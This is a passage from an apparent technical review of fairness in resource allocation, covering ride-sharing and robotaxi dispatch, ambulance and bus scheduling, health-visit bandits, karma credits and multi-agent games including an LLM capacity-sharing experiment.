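Planners can apply maximin directly to service rates. *Fairness-aware Strategic Design of Station-based Electric Car-Sharing Systems* (2026) calculates the fraction of each user group's trips that the system accepts on each of several representative days, then takes a weighted average over those days. The planning program maximises the lowest of these group averages. Since it averages over days before taking the minimum, a group with full service on weekdays and none at weekends would count as 71% served.

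A service rate also doesn't measure how long passengers wait. *HCRide* (2025) defines fairness by waiting time. Within a region, two passengers who request rides in the same hour should wait equally long. Between regions, the paper compares expected average waits, which it models as inversely proportional to the ratio of drivers to passengers, so a region with half as many drivers per passenger has twice the expected wait.

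Waiting times need to be reported with the service rate, because a fleet can shorten its average wait by refusing distant passengers. If eight passengers wait 4 minutes and two wait 20, the average is 7.2 minutes, but it falls to 4 if the fleet refuses the last two.

Delay can also vary between places after the vehicle has set off. *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (2026) studies delays that arise when a fleet shares a road network of limited capacity. It separates differences in delay due to trip length from those due to where the trip starts or ends. Without that separation, an outlying district might seem badly treated only because its trips are longer.

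### Variance in the Manhattan experiment

Kumar and Yeoh tested GIFF, their method of adjusting existing payoff estimates, on a simulated fleet of 1,000 vehicles in Manhattan. The ride requests came from a real New York City dataset and covered 8am to noon. Several passengers could share a vehicle, so the dispatcher chose among groups of passengers for each vehicle.

To measure fairness to passengers, Kumar and Yeoh grouped requests by origin and destination neighbourhood and calculated the variance of the groups' service rates. For drivers, they calculated the variance in trips per driver. They compared both variances with the overall service rate as the weight on fairness increased.

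The rival method, Simple Incentives, comes from *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems* (2023). It adds a fairness bonus or penalty to the value of each possible assignment. Kumar and Yeoh also tested a variant, SI(+), that keeps the bonuses and sets the penalties to zero.

For passengers, GIFF gave a better trade-off between variance and overall service than the original Simple Incentives. SI(+) improved the trade-off slightly, and GIFF matched it once Kumar and Yeoh made the same change to GIFF. Both approaches kept reducing the variance between passenger groups as the fairness weight rose.

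GIFF and SI(+) differed more in their results for drivers. At higher weights, GIFF continued to reduce the variance in trips, but SI(+) eventually increased it, leaving drivers less equal than they would have been with no fairness adjustment. This may be partly because SI(+) has no penalty for giving another trip to a driver who is already far ahead. An operator can't assume that a larger fairness weight produces a fairer result.

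Variance measures how unequal service is, not the minimum level of service or starvation. As with drivers' payoffs, it can be low because everyone does badly. For example, a fleet that served only 20% of requests in both districts would have zero variance.

Reporting the overall service rate alongside the variance, as Kumar and Yeoh do, would expose that case but not every case. Take five groups of equal size:

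| Service rates of the five groups | Average | Variance (squared percentage points) | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 70%, 70%, 70%, 70% | 60% | 400 | 20% |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 100% | 60% | 400 | 50% |

The two rows have the same average and variance, but the worst-served group in the first gets less than half the service of the worst-served group in the second. Variance between routes also gives a route with two requests the same weight as one with 2,000.

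The 2023 paper proves that a high enough fairness weight raises the minimum service rate among passenger groups, provided that the unadjusted assignment sent another group a vehicle that could have served a request from the worst-served group. A remote district may not meet this condition. If no vehicle can reach its passengers in time, changing the weight in that round can't help them, and the operator would have to send empty vehicles there in advance.

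### Tasks that wait for robots

*DISPATCH* (Liu, Mohanty and colleagues, 2025) measures fairness across tasks that teams of simulated robots must find and complete. The tasks are scattered around an area with walls and obstacles. They are therefore the agents whose payoffs count, and the robots are the scarce resource. A task's payoff is 0.97^d multiplied by how well its robot's skills fit the task, where d is the distance the robot travels.

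Their preferred rule, named after the economists Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale, maximises the sum of the logarithms of these payoffs, weighted by each task's importance. With equal weights, this is proportional fairness.

Liu and colleagues compare this rule with two others. The Hungarian baseline maximises the total skill match and ignores distance. The min–max baseline minimises the longest distance any robot travels and ignores skills. Each task's payoff is divided by the task's importance, and the fairness score is the mean of the resulting values divided by their standard deviation, so a higher score means more even service. Each cell below gives the completion time, then the fairness score, for a dispatcher that can see the whole area.

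| Rule | 3 robots | 7 robots | 10 robots | 15 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenberg–Gale | 2.61 / 3.14 | 3.03 / 1.91 | 2.76 / 1.83 | 3.10 / 1.68 |
| Hungarian | 3.49 / 3.39 | 6.65 / 1.45 | 5.51 / 1.35 | 6.14 / 1.20 |
| Min–max distance | 4.13 / 2.17 | 7.07 / 1.51 | 5.84 / 1.33 | 6.77 / 1.20 |

With seven or more robots, the Eisenberg–Gale rule was the fairest and the fastest, and total travel distances differed by less than 3% between the rules. With three robots, the Hungarian baseline had a slightly higher fairness score. Liu and colleagues attributed this exception to the small sample.

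They also report Jain's index, another measure of evenness, and treat its agreement with their own score as robust evidence. But the two measures are not independent, because Jain's index for a single run equals F²/(1 + F²), where F is their fairness score for that run. Both therefore always rank two runs in the same order and can disagree only after averaging over many runs. That presumably explains why, with three robots, the Hungarian baseline leads on one score and trails slightly on the other (0.81 against 0.83).

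The min–max baseline equalises travel, whereas the fairness score depends on payoffs that include skill, so the baseline's low scores don't show that maximin treats tasks badly. Liu and colleagues did not test a maximin rule for the tasks, which would maximise the lowest task payoff.

The score also doesn't capture delay that affects all tasks alike. In one version, robots explore together and assign themselves to tasks only after finding a set number of them. With 15 robots, this version's fairness score was 1.63, close to the 1.68 of the dispatcher with full information, but completing all the tasks took more than twice as long (6.90 against 3.10). Every task has its own robot in these simulations, so no task goes unserved, and starvation could only mean a long wait.

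### The starvation factor in shared rides

Gopalakrishnan, Mukherjee and Tulabandhula (2016), in *The Costs and Benefits of Sharing*, use the word "starvation" for detours. A passenger's starvation factor is the distance travelled in the shared car divided by the direct distance. Someone who lives 5 km from the destination and travels 8 km has a factor of 1.6. The measure covers passengers who do get a ride, so it is not one of the four versions of starvation defined earlier.

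Gopalakrishnan and colleagues ask how large the factor can become if each new pickup must leave the passengers already on board no worse off, counting both fares and the inconvenience of the detour. For passengers with a common destination, the answer depends on how much they mind detours.

| Passengers' view of an extra kilometre | Upper limit on the factor | Limit with 4 passengers | Unavoidable in some cases with 4 passengers |
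|---|---|---|---|
| They don't mind it | 2ⁿ | 16 | 4 |
| It bothers them as much as it costs to drive | 2√n | 4 | 2.1 |
| They can't tolerate it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The exponential case is easiest to see on a straight road. Suppose four passengers live 1, 2, 4 and 8 km from the destination in the same direction, and the car picks up the nearest first. It then drives 7 km outwards to collect the others and 8 km back, so the first passenger travels 15 km to get somewhere 1 km away. The rule permits this route if the passengers don't mind detours, because each new passenger's fare can cover the extra driving. If the car picked up the furthest passenger first, everyone would travel only their direct distance, a factor of 1. The worst case therefore comes from a bad route that the rule allows but a good dispatcher would avoid.

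Protecting the passengers on board can leave others without a ride. In the middle row of the table, the second pickup may lengthen the route by at most half of the new passenger's direct distance, the third by at most a third and the fourth by at most a quarter. The area from which the car can collect another passenger shrinks as the car fills up and approaches the destination. A passenger just outside that area gets no ride in that car, and the starvation factor doesn't count people who never board.

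### Robotaxi fleets with one owner

In a robotaxi fleet, the main distributive question is whose requests go unserved. An operator with human drivers has to consider how both trips and income are divided, but in a robotaxi fleet one owner collects all the fares. If one car earns $400 in a day and another earns $100, the owner receives the same total as if each had earned $250. Inequality between vehicles therefore matters little, although the owner may want to spread the wear evenly.

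Recent research on electric fleets mostly optimises goals other than fairness. Afèche and colleagues maximise expected profit, defined as revenue minus the cost of repositioning. Their case study has 7,000 vehicles and 64 Manhattan zones. On Monday afternoons and evenings, the whole fleet was in use and served only 69.6% of demand. Taking battery charge into account raised profit by at least 10.5% at these times.

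The gains were concentrated downtown, and Afèche and colleagues describe the revenue losses elsewhere as negligible. Service can still fall sharply in a district where little revenue is lost. In the two-district example, the outskirts bring in less than 4% of fares under the highest-revenue policy, so ending service there would hardly reduce total revenue.

Dai and colleagues maximise long-run average reward, which is fares minus the costs of repositioning and charging. Passengers in their model leave if no vehicle is assigned to them or reaches them in time, but the reward formula includes no penalty for losing them. They use the same objective to advise on where to put chargers. Fifteen chargers in Midtown produced about the same reward as 30 spread evenly over all regions, but average reward doesn't show whether the Midtown chargers served the outer regions equally well.

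Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Action-Resource Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Electric HGV Fleets*, study electric trucks that share charging stations on long routes. They judge a fleet by its latest arrival, average charging cost, average time in charging queues and average number of charges. The latest arrival is a worst-case measure because it depends only on the slowest truck. None of the four measures includes the number of unserved customers. Xu and colleagues report the four results separately because they know of no validated formula for trading one off against another.

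### Penalties for poor service

A regulator could penalize operators for unserved demand, but to raise the lowest service rate it has to set penalties or targets by district. In the two-district example, serving one more outlying passenger means refusing three central ones and costs the fleet $12 in fares. A fine of more than $12 for each refused request from the outskirts would therefore change the fleet's choice. The same fine for every refused request, regardless of district, would make the fleet even less willing to serve the outskirts, because each additional passenger it served there would avoid one fine and incur three.

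*Regulating Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Operators with Fixed and Adaptive Penalties* (2026) simulates such a scheme, with a target service rate for each region and penalties for falling short. The operator responded by lowering its afternoon prices, especially in the southern regions, and sending more empty vehicles there. At peak times it could adjust little, and the net flow of empty vehicles into the southern regions rose by only eight. Penalties therefore improved availability when the fleet had spare capacity, but could not guarantee that the operator met its targets at peak demand.

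A stricter target raised the average penalty from $22 to $36 and total payments from $1,114 to $3,623, which reduced the operator's reward. A larger fleet narrowed the service gaps without raising the average penalty, but each vehicle earned less and some of the extra passengers came from public transport.

### Public data on unserved requests

California collects some of the data needed to check service by area, but the public can see little of it. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services in the state, posts the operators' quarterly reports. According to its *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* page, updated on 18 August 2026, Waymo has claimed confidentiality for parts of its reports, as has Zoox for parts of its recent pilot programme reports. Those fields remain redacted while the commission reviews the claims.

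Waymo's overall service rate is available. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, which compiles the commission's files, gives these figures for Waymo's driverless service in 2025:

| Quarter of 2025 | Requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| First | 95.9% |
| Second | 95.0% |
| Third | 95.3% |
| Fourth | 95.5% |

About 175,000 of the 3.9 million requests in the fourth quarter went unfulfilled. Robotaxi Tracker gives no breakdown by area, although the reports covered 1,796 census tracts, the small districts that the US census uses. If every tract had the same number of requests, an overall fulfillment rate of 95.5% could mean that each tract had that same rate, or that about 80 tracts had no requests fulfilled and the rest had all of theirs fulfilled. People who saw a long estimated wait and closed the app may not appear in the figures.

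More recent data have the same gap. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported on 25 November that Waymo completed 4.08 million rides in California in the third quarter. Waymo's filing listed 6,298 tracts in 18 counties, but Waymo redacted the number of trips in each tract. Hubbard points out that the list shows the area Waymo reports on, which may differ from where people got rides.

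Hubbard also found that 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove had no rider, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. One explanation he offers is that the fleet may have grown faster than demand. In that case, passengers in outlying areas might find vehicles easily, as they did in the 2026 simulation when supply was plentiful. But empty miles could also come from preparations for expansion or from inefficient positioning while Waymo was returning to freeways, so the figure doesn't show how evenly the company serves its territory.

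The commission asks for more detail about passengers who need wheelchair-accessible vehicles. Companies in the robotaxi pilot programme must report how many accessible rides passengers requested, how many went unfulfilled because no suitable vehicle was available, and how many the operator denied. The basic list for pilots includes how long each vehicle waits between passengers, but not how long passengers wait for a vehicle. For conventional ride-hailing, a form that Uber submitted to the commission requires the number of accessible trips requested and completed in each census tract. From these numbers, anyone could calculate the lowest share of requests completed in any tract and count the tracts where no request was completed.

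## Buses, ambulances and health visits

Public services usually deal with the same people for months or years, so a dispatcher who underserves a district one day can make up for it later. The minimum payoff then depends on the period over which it is measured and on whether the dispatcher uses expected or actual payoffs, as in the earlier examples of turn-taking and a coin toss.

### Four ways to apply maximin over time

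Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, distinguish two choices. A dispatcher can compare agents at each stage, for example every day, or over the whole sequence of stages, and it can compare either expected or realised results. Combining these choices gives four criteria.

In their smallest example, two agents must do a task twice. Each time, the dispatcher can give the task to one agent, who bears a cost of 10, or split it, which costs each agent 8. The table shows the cost to the worst-off agent under each criterion, so lower is better. The two "each stage" columns show the worst cost at stage one plus the worst cost at stage two.

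| Policy | Each stage, expected | Each stage, realised | Whole sequence, expected | Whole sequence, realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the task both times | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Agent 1 first, then agent 2 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| A new coin toss each time | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| One coin toss for who goes first | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Splitting the task is the best policy only if the dispatcher judges policies by realised costs at each stage. Its total cost to the two agents is 32, compared with 20 for every other policy. Tossing a coin each time gives both agents the same prospects, but half the time one agent gets the task twice and bears a cost of 20. This policy ranks below turn-taking only under the last criterion.

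All four criteria agree when the dispatcher maximises average payoff, because taking sums and expectations in any order gives the same result.

### Spare buses for a city and a suburb

Hall and colleagues' larger example has two agents, a city and a suburb, that share 13 buses. Six buses normally serve the city and three serve the suburb, and the operator assigns the four spare buses each day. Demand is constant in the suburb but switches at random between moderate and high in the city. Each bus takes an hour to complete its route, so travellers in a zone with n buses wait 30/n minutes on average. Without the spare buses, the average wait is 5 minutes in the city and 10 in the suburb. A zone's payoff is the total waiting time that the spare buses save its travellers.

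To see how maximin works here, suppose the suburb has 1,000 travellers a day and the city has 3,200 on a moderate day and 7,000 on a busy one. (These figures are illustrative, and they ignore buses that are out for maintenance, which the paper includes.)

| Day | Spares (city, suburb) | Minutes saved, city | Minutes saved, suburb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 2, 2 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Moderate | 1, 3 | 2,286 | 5,000 |
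| Busy | 1, 3 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Busy | 2, 2 | 8,750 | 4,000 |

An operator that applies maximin every day gives the city two spares on a moderate day but only one on a busy day, because on a busy day one spare saves as much time in the city as three do in the suburb. Over one day of each kind, each zone saves 9,000 minutes. If the operator instead gives the city two spares on the busy day and one on the moderate day, the suburb still saves 9,000 minutes and the city saves 11,036.

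Hall and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated seven-day weeks. Under the criterion that compares realised payoffs every day, the operator sent more spares to the suburb on busy days, and the zones' weekly totals were worse than under the other criteria. Under both criteria based on expected payoffs, the operator sent more spares to the city on busy days and compensated the suburb on moderate days. This left the zones nearly equal in a typical week, when about a quarter of the days were busy.

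In a week with only busy days and no moderate ones, the suburb fell far behind. With the illustrative figures, seven busy days with two spares each would save the city 61,250 minutes and the suburb only 28,000. The fourth criterion compares realised totals over the whole week. It greatly reduced the gap in both kinds of week because the operator kept a running total for each zone and compensated whichever was behind.

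That criterion therefore requires memory of past allocations, whereas the operator needs only the date and the current situation to apply the other three. Hall and colleagues suggest that older allocations could count for less, as past payoffs did in the job game.

The result also depends on measuring payoff as total minutes saved. On a busy day with one spare in the city and three in the suburb, each zone saves 5,000 minutes, but a city traveller saves 43 seconds and a suburban traveller 5 minutes. If payoff were minutes saved per traveller, demand would not matter, and maximin would give the city three of the four spares every day. If payoff were the remaining wait, maximin would give the suburb at least three.

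### Compensation that never arrives

Judging fairness over a whole period lets a dispatcher serve someone badly now and make up for it later. But the dispatcher may never do so if it keeps revising its plan. Many automated systems use model predictive control, in which a program plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and plans again from the new situation.

Hall and colleagues show the danger of replanning at every step with households that share a power grid. One maximin plan gave a household no grid energy in the first few steps and compensated it later. If the program makes a similar plan at every step, it never carries out the later part. The household may then never get energy from the grid, even though every plan satisfies maximin.

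In another test, Hall and colleagues reduced the capacity of a power line that served three households. The maximin plan spread the burden across all consumers. But when the program replanned at every step, maximin left the most affected household worse off than minimising total cost did, and the total cost was 13% higher. Adding each household's past treatment to the calculation would address the cause, but they say that proving fairness for the results people actually get is still an open problem.

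### One ambulance and two districts

Repetition can make an allocation fairer when the resource is hard to divide. *Fairness over Time in Dynamic Resource Allocation with an Application in Healthcare* (Lodi, Olivier and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a single indivisible unit. The unit could be an ambulance that must stay in one of two districts all day, with the districts as the agents. District A gains 2 from a day with the ambulance, perhaps because its hospital is further away, and district B gains 1.

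On any single day, one district gets nothing. Over three days, the ambulance can spend one day in A and two in B, so that each district gains 2. Their combined gain is then 4, compared with 6 if the ambulance always stayed in A, so equality reduces the combined gain by a third.

If the ambulance could move during the day and each district's gain were proportional to the hours it spent there, 8 hours in A and 16 in B would give each district two-thirds of a point every day. That is the same average as the three-day rota, with no day on which a district goes without. Lodi and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Repetition adds nothing if two conditions are met:

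- The set of feasible allocations is convex, meaning that any blend of two feasible allocations is also feasible.
- Each agent's payoff is linear in the allocation, so half of the change in allocation produces half of the change in payoff.

The proof averages the allocations from all the rounds. The first condition makes this average allocation feasible in a single round, and the second makes it give each agent a payoff equal to that agent's average payoff over the rounds. The dispatcher could therefore be as fair on the first day as it could be over a year.

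A lottery can also balance the districts' payoffs, but only in expectation. If the ambulance goes to A with a probability of one-third each day, both districts have an expected payoff of two-thirds of a point from the first day, so repetition can't make their expected payoffs more equal. It can still make the payoffs they actually receive more equal. With a separate draw each day, A has a 30% chance of not getting the ambulance in three days, while the rota guarantees that A gets it once.

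### How long equality takes

The ambulance rota is short because the gains are 2 and 1. With gains of 5 and 3, equal totals would take eight days, three in A and five in B. Exact equality can take impractically long. In another of Lodi and colleagues' examples, each party also gets part of the benefit when the other has the resource, as a district might from an ambulance next door. Equality then takes 1,109 rounds, or about three years of daily decisions. The difference is still about 13% after five rounds but can be as small as 0.1% after 15, so a planner who accepts a small inequality can promise a fair result within weeks.

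The planner also has to look ahead. Lodi and colleagues prove that choosing the fairest option each day can lead to a very unfair result over time. Suppose an ambulance in district 2 gives that district a benefit of 1 and neighbouring district 1 a benefit of one-half. An ambulance in district 3 gives 1 to district 3 and one-half to district 1. An ambulance in district 1 gives that district a tiny benefit and the others none.

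Alternating between districts 2 and 3 gives all three districts a total of 1 after two days. But after the first day, that schedule leaves a gap of 1 between the best-off and worst-off districts, while stationing the ambulance in district 1 leaves almost no gap. A dispatcher that minimises the gap each day therefore keeps the ambulance in district 1 indefinitely.

Lodi and colleagues apply their method to Utrecht, in the Netherlands, which they divide into 217 zones served by 18 ambulance bases and 19 ambulances. A zone counts as covered if enough ambulances can reach it within 15 minutes. The number required ranges from one to four, depending on population density. Payoffs are nonlinear because a zone that only half the required ambulances can reach in time counts as uncovered.

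The plan must cover at least 95% of the zones every day for 30 days. On its own, this rule would allow the same ten zones to go without coverage all month. If the same shortfall were spread evenly, each zone would miss only one or two days. The researchers therefore minimise the difference in days covered between the most and least covered zones. They also limit how many ambulances can change base from one day to the next, which can rule out an otherwise fair rota.

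### Patients who never get a visit

For some services, the benefit of a visit depends on the person's condition, which changes whether or not anyone visits. Researchers model this with restless bandits, in which each "arm" is an agent, such as a patient, who moves at random between a good state and a bad one. A visit makes the good state more likely, but health workers can visit only a few patients at each step. The standard method scores each patient by how much a visit would improve long-run results (the Whittle index) and sends workers to the patients with the highest scores.

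Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, simulated 100 patients sharing ten visits per step for 1,000 steps. An equal division would have given each patient 100 visits. Under the standard method, almost half of the patients received no visits, while about 30% received more than 50 each. Li and Varakantham warn that a neglected patient may reach a bad state in which a visit does little good, making the program even less likely to choose that patient later.

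Even patients who would benefit from visits can receive none. Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021), in *Planning to Fairly Allocate*, simulated pairs of such patients, with one visit available at each of 365 steps. In 515 of 1,000 simulations, one patient's score was always higher, so that patient got every visit and the other got none.

Li and Varakantham's remedy is to guarantee every patient at least η visits in any period of L steps. The program follows the usual scores until a patient is about to fall below the minimum, then gives that patient the visit that would have gone to the lowest-scoring patient on the day's list. They prove that waiting until the last moment is optimal under certain conditions on how patients' states change. With a minimum of two visits, the loss of benefit was small when the period was 30 steps or more but significant when it was 15.

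The constraint can also apply to regions instead of individuals. Two visits to the same person would then satisfy a region's minimum of two, even if no one else there was visited.

### What a minimum costs

Herlihy and colleagues measured the loss more precisely by simulating 100 patients over 180 steps, with 20 visits per step. Their method, ProbFair, gives each patient a fixed probability of a visit at each step, no lower than a chosen minimum. The other two minimum-service rules in the table divide time into blocks and guarantee every patient a visit in each block.

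The benefit column runs from 0% for no visits to 100% for the standard method. Unevenness is the distance from a strict rota, as a percentage of the standard method's distance.

| Rule | Minimum visits per patient | Benefit | Unevenness of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | None | 100% | 100% |
| Fairness term in the objective | None | 85.1% | 95.8% |
| ProbFair, low minimum | 10 expected | 88.7% | 81.8% |
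| One visit in every 18 steps | 10 actual | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| ProbFair, higher minimum | 18 expected | 80.8% | 60.0% |
| One visit in every 10 steps | 18 actual | 81.5% | 52.7% |
| Strict rota | 36 actual | 57.0% | 0% |

A modest minimum loses much less benefit than equality does. Guaranteeing 18 visits per patient commits half of all visits but loses about a fifth of the benefit, while the rota loses more than two-fifths. ProbFair also loses a little because it ignores patients' current states. It kept 97.4% of the benefit with no minimum, so the low minimum accounts for about 9 of the 11 percentage points it lost.

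Expected and actual minimums give patients different assurances. A patient at ProbFair's low minimum has a 1-in-18 chance of a visit at each step, so the chance of getting none in any given 18 steps is 36%. The block rule prevents this within a block, but a patient visited at the start of one block and the end of the next still goes 34 steps without a visit. Li and Varakantham's version prevents such a gap because it applies to every period of the chosen length, wherever the period starts.

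### A constraint or a term in the objective

The fairness term in the table, taken from earlier work by other researchers, heavily penalises leaving a patient in a probable bad state. It kept less of the benefit than ProbFair did with its low minimum and left visits almost as uneven as the standard method did. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the penalty concerns patients' health, while the unevenness score counts visits. A patient who stays well without visits does not trigger the penalty but still counts as neglected in the unevenness score. Herlihy and colleagues chose to equalise visits because the program controls them directly and health only indirectly.

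Still, no term of this kind guarantees anyone a visit. Suppose visiting one patient adds 0.5 to the objective and visiting another adds 0.1. A fairness bonus of 0.3 for the second patient never changes the choice. A bonus that grows by 0.05 with each step of waiting equals the difference after eight steps and exceeds it after nine, but the second patient is then chosen only if the first patient's benefit hasn't risen and no other patient scores higher. Herlihy and colleagues similarly point out that giving every overdue patient's score the same boost doesn't change the order among those patients, and there may be more of them than visits.

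A constraint guarantees the minimum, however much it lowers the average payoff, as long as the minimum is feasible. For ProbFair, the minimum probability can't exceed the number of visits per step divided by the number of patients, which is 20% in the simulations. Li and Varakantham's feasibility condition is too loose because it allows their 15-step case. Two visits for each of 100 patients take 200 visits, but 15 steps provide only 150, so no schedule could meet that minimum.

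A minimum can also fail because of timing, even when there are enough visits in total to meet it. If 50 patients reach their last permitted day together, ten visits are not enough, even if the workers had plenty of time the week before. The program then has to visit some of these patients earlier.

When a minimum is infeasible, a strict constraint yields no schedule, while a term in the objective still does. The designer can combine the two by setting a minimum and penalising any shortfall in the objective. Suppose there are 150 visits for 100 patients who should get two each. The dispatcher could give everyone one visit and 50 of them a second, or give 75 patients two visits and the other 25 none. Both schedules fall 50 visits short, so a fixed penalty per missing visit scores them equally. Squaring each patient's shortfall gives total penalties of 50 for the first schedule and 100 for the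 second, so the schedule that visits every patient scores better.

### Equal access and equal reward

A minimum number of visits partly equalises access, but people with more urgent needs lose more when they go without. Elokda and colleagues, who defined access and reward fairness for contests between two agents, propose settling those contests with credits called karma. Both agents bid credits, and the higher bidder wins and gives up the credits it bid. These go either to the loser or into a pool shared among everyone. An agent can therefore save credits for important trips by giving way on unimportant ones. Credits have no value outside the system, so people can't use their wealth to buy access.

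In the simulations, an agent that loses a contest receives a penalty of 1 if its need is ordinary and 10 if it is urgent. In one test, most agents had urgent needs 10% of the time, but a tenth of all agents had them 50% of the time. The average losses below follow from the rules of the contest.

| Rule | Share won, most agents | Share won, often-urgent agents | Average loss, most agents | Average loss, often-urgent agents |
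|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.95 | 2.75 |
| More urgent agent wins | 48% | 68% | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Karma | 50.7% | 43.6% | Not reported | At least 1.14 |

The coin toss gives equal access, but the often-urgent agents lose almost three times as much as the others. Letting the more urgent agent win makes losses almost equal but access much less equal. It also lowers the average loss for both groups. But a dispatcher can't simply adopt that rule, because every agent would have a reason to claim its need was urgent.

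Under karma, such claims use up an agent's credits. When all agents had the same pattern of needs and cared enough about the future, karma came close to the lowest possible average loss, with much more equal access and rewards than the rule that favours urgency. But it gives no extra credits to agents that often have urgent needs. In the test above, these agents won only 43.6% of their contests, so they must have lost some urgent ones, and their average loss was at least 1.14.

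Credits can also favour agents that plan further ahead. In a mixed population, these agents bid slightly less, accumulated more credits and won more often in the long run. A small tax on large balances, with the revenue shared equally among all agents, removed most of this advantage.

The often-urgent agents get less access, and whether that is unfair depends on what their urgency represents. Elokda and colleagues intend the urgency scale to compare one agent's needs at different times more than the needs of different agents. On that view, an agent that calls half of its trips urgent has no claim to more trips than anyone else. If the agents were patients and the often-urgent ones had a chronic illness, equal credits would disadvantage them for being ill. The system could give them a larger share of the pooled credits, but someone would then have to verify who was ill.

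## Agents that compete without a dispatcher

Karma replaces the dispatcher with bids, but a fixed rule still decides who wins each contest. Software agents often share servers, roads or energy without such a rule, and each decides for itself whether to try for the resource. They can waste much of it, and wasting less could raise average payoff, minimum payoff and service together. Payoff can also differ from service, because some of the games researchers use reward agents for things other than getting the resource.

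### Equal rewards without turn-taking

*Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* tests groups of two to ten learning programs in the Honey-Jar Game. The name comes from a picture of bear cubs that share one jar of honey and cannot communicate, although each can see whether the others are approaching. In every episode, each agent heads for the jar or holds back:

- An agent that arrives alone gets 100.
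- If several agents arrive together, but not all of them, each gets 100/n, where n is the number of agents.
- If all the agents arrive together, nobody gets anything.

The best outcome is a rota in which each agent arrives alone once in every n episodes. No one enforces it, so the agents would have to learn it from experience.

The paper's reward-fairness score is the average payoff divided by the highest payoff, so it equals 1 when all agents earn the same. In a large group, it falls only slightly if one agent gets nothing. For example, if nine of ten agents earn the same and the tenth earns nothing, the score is 0.9.

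Rotational Periodicity counts only the episodes that an agent wins alone. It averages two scores for each agent, frequency and rhythm, then averages the results over all agents. The frequency score compares an agent's number of wins with an equal share. An agent with half its share scores 0.5, and one with at least twice its share scores 0. The rhythm score compares the agent's mean wait with n − 1 episodes, the wait under a perfect rotation, by dividing the smaller number by the larger.

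The table compares the learning agents with agents that move at random. Total payoff is a fraction of the highest possible total.

| Agents | Total payoff (learning, random) | Reward fairness (learning, random) | Rotational Periodicity (learning, random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52, 0.87 | 0.92, 0.97 | 0.195, 0.633 |
| 5 | 0.46, 0.73 | 0.96, 0.95 | 0.085, 0.456 |
| 8 | 0.40, 0.53 | 0.99, 0.89 | 0.028, 0.261 |
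| 10 | 0.41, 0.44 | 0.99, 0.91 | 0.014, 0.187 |

With three or more agents, reward fairness exceeded 0.92, yet the learning agents took turns less well than random ones. Reward fairness can be high despite poor turn-taking because agents that arrive together get equal payoffs. Average payoff shows the poor turn-taking in small groups, but barely shows it with ten agents, where the learning and random agents' total payoffs are almost the same. With two agents, one agent took nearly every win, and reward fairness fell to 0.49.

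The paper attributes the failure to how the agents learn. Early in training they often act at random and sometimes win alone, but as they experiment less, they settle into habits that don't include taking turns. In a hand-built sequence where three or four of five agents stop winning after the first 5% to 10% of the run, Rotational Periodicity falls to about 0.085, which is the learning agents' score.

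### Equal totals and different waits

Rotational Periodicity is meant to detect irregular turns but only partly does so. Suppose agents A and B compete for eight episodes and each wins four. The first two sequences in the table are worked examples from the paper, and the same formulas give the scores for the third.

| Winners in order | Longest wait | Rotational Periodicity | Pairs of consecutive episodes in which both agents win |
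|---|---|---|---|
| ABABABAB | 1 episode | 1.00 | 100% |
| ABBAABBA | 2 episodes | 0.89 | 57% |
| AAAABBBB | 4 episodes | 1.00 | 14% |

The sequence with the longest wait gets a perfect score. A waits 0 episodes in each of the three gaps between its wins and 4 episodes at the end, so its mean wait is 1, the same as in the rota. This contradicts the paper's claim that only perfect alternation satisfies both parts of the measure.

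The problem persists in longer runs. An agent with k wins in ν episodes spends ν − k episodes waiting, divided into about k periods, so its mean wait depends almost entirely on its number of wins, and the rhythm score adds little information to the frequency score. For agents that share wins equally, Rotational Periodicity would be close to 1 whether they alternated every episode or every thousand episodes.

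The result for the learning agents still stands, because an older measure that looks at short stretches of episodes gives the same result. For two agents that never tie, this measure is the last column of the table. With three agents, the learning programs scored 0.112 and random ones 0.323, and with ten, the scores were 0.004 and 0.065. The paper favours Rotational Periodicity partly because it is up to 20 times faster to compute in the experiments, but a program can also find the longest wait in a single pass through the list of winners.

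Knowing who won the previous episode raised the ten learning agents' Rotational Periodicity from 0.014 to 0.162, still below the random agents' 0.187. The paper suggests that the extra information made the agents less predictable because it created more situations than they could learn about. All the learning agents used a simple method that stores a separate estimate for each situation, so the results don't show whether better learners would find the rota.

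### The capacity game

In the El Farol bar problem, which W. Brian Arthur described in 1994, people decide independently whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) gives language models a version of this problem. In each round, each of three or four agents either asks for one unit of a resource or stays away. The system can supply one or two units, depending on the run. Every agent that asked gets a unit unless the requests exceed this capacity, in which case the system overloads and nobody gets one.

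The agents were told the capacity, the number of players and the number of requests in each of the last five to ten rounds. They could not communicate. Most had a short personality description, such as cautious or optimistic. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A clustering program found three groups across 43 runs with 154 agents in total. The fourth column shows the number of rounds in which an agent asked and there was no overload.

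| Group | Rounds in which the agent asked | Requests that succeeded | Rounds in which it got a unit | Mean longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive (42 agents) | 58.6% | 62.4% | 38.0% | 10.6 rounds |
| Conservative (38 agents) | 20.0% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 73.5 rounds |
| Opportunistic (74 agents) | 84.5% | 13.1% | 10.8% | 35.0 rounds |

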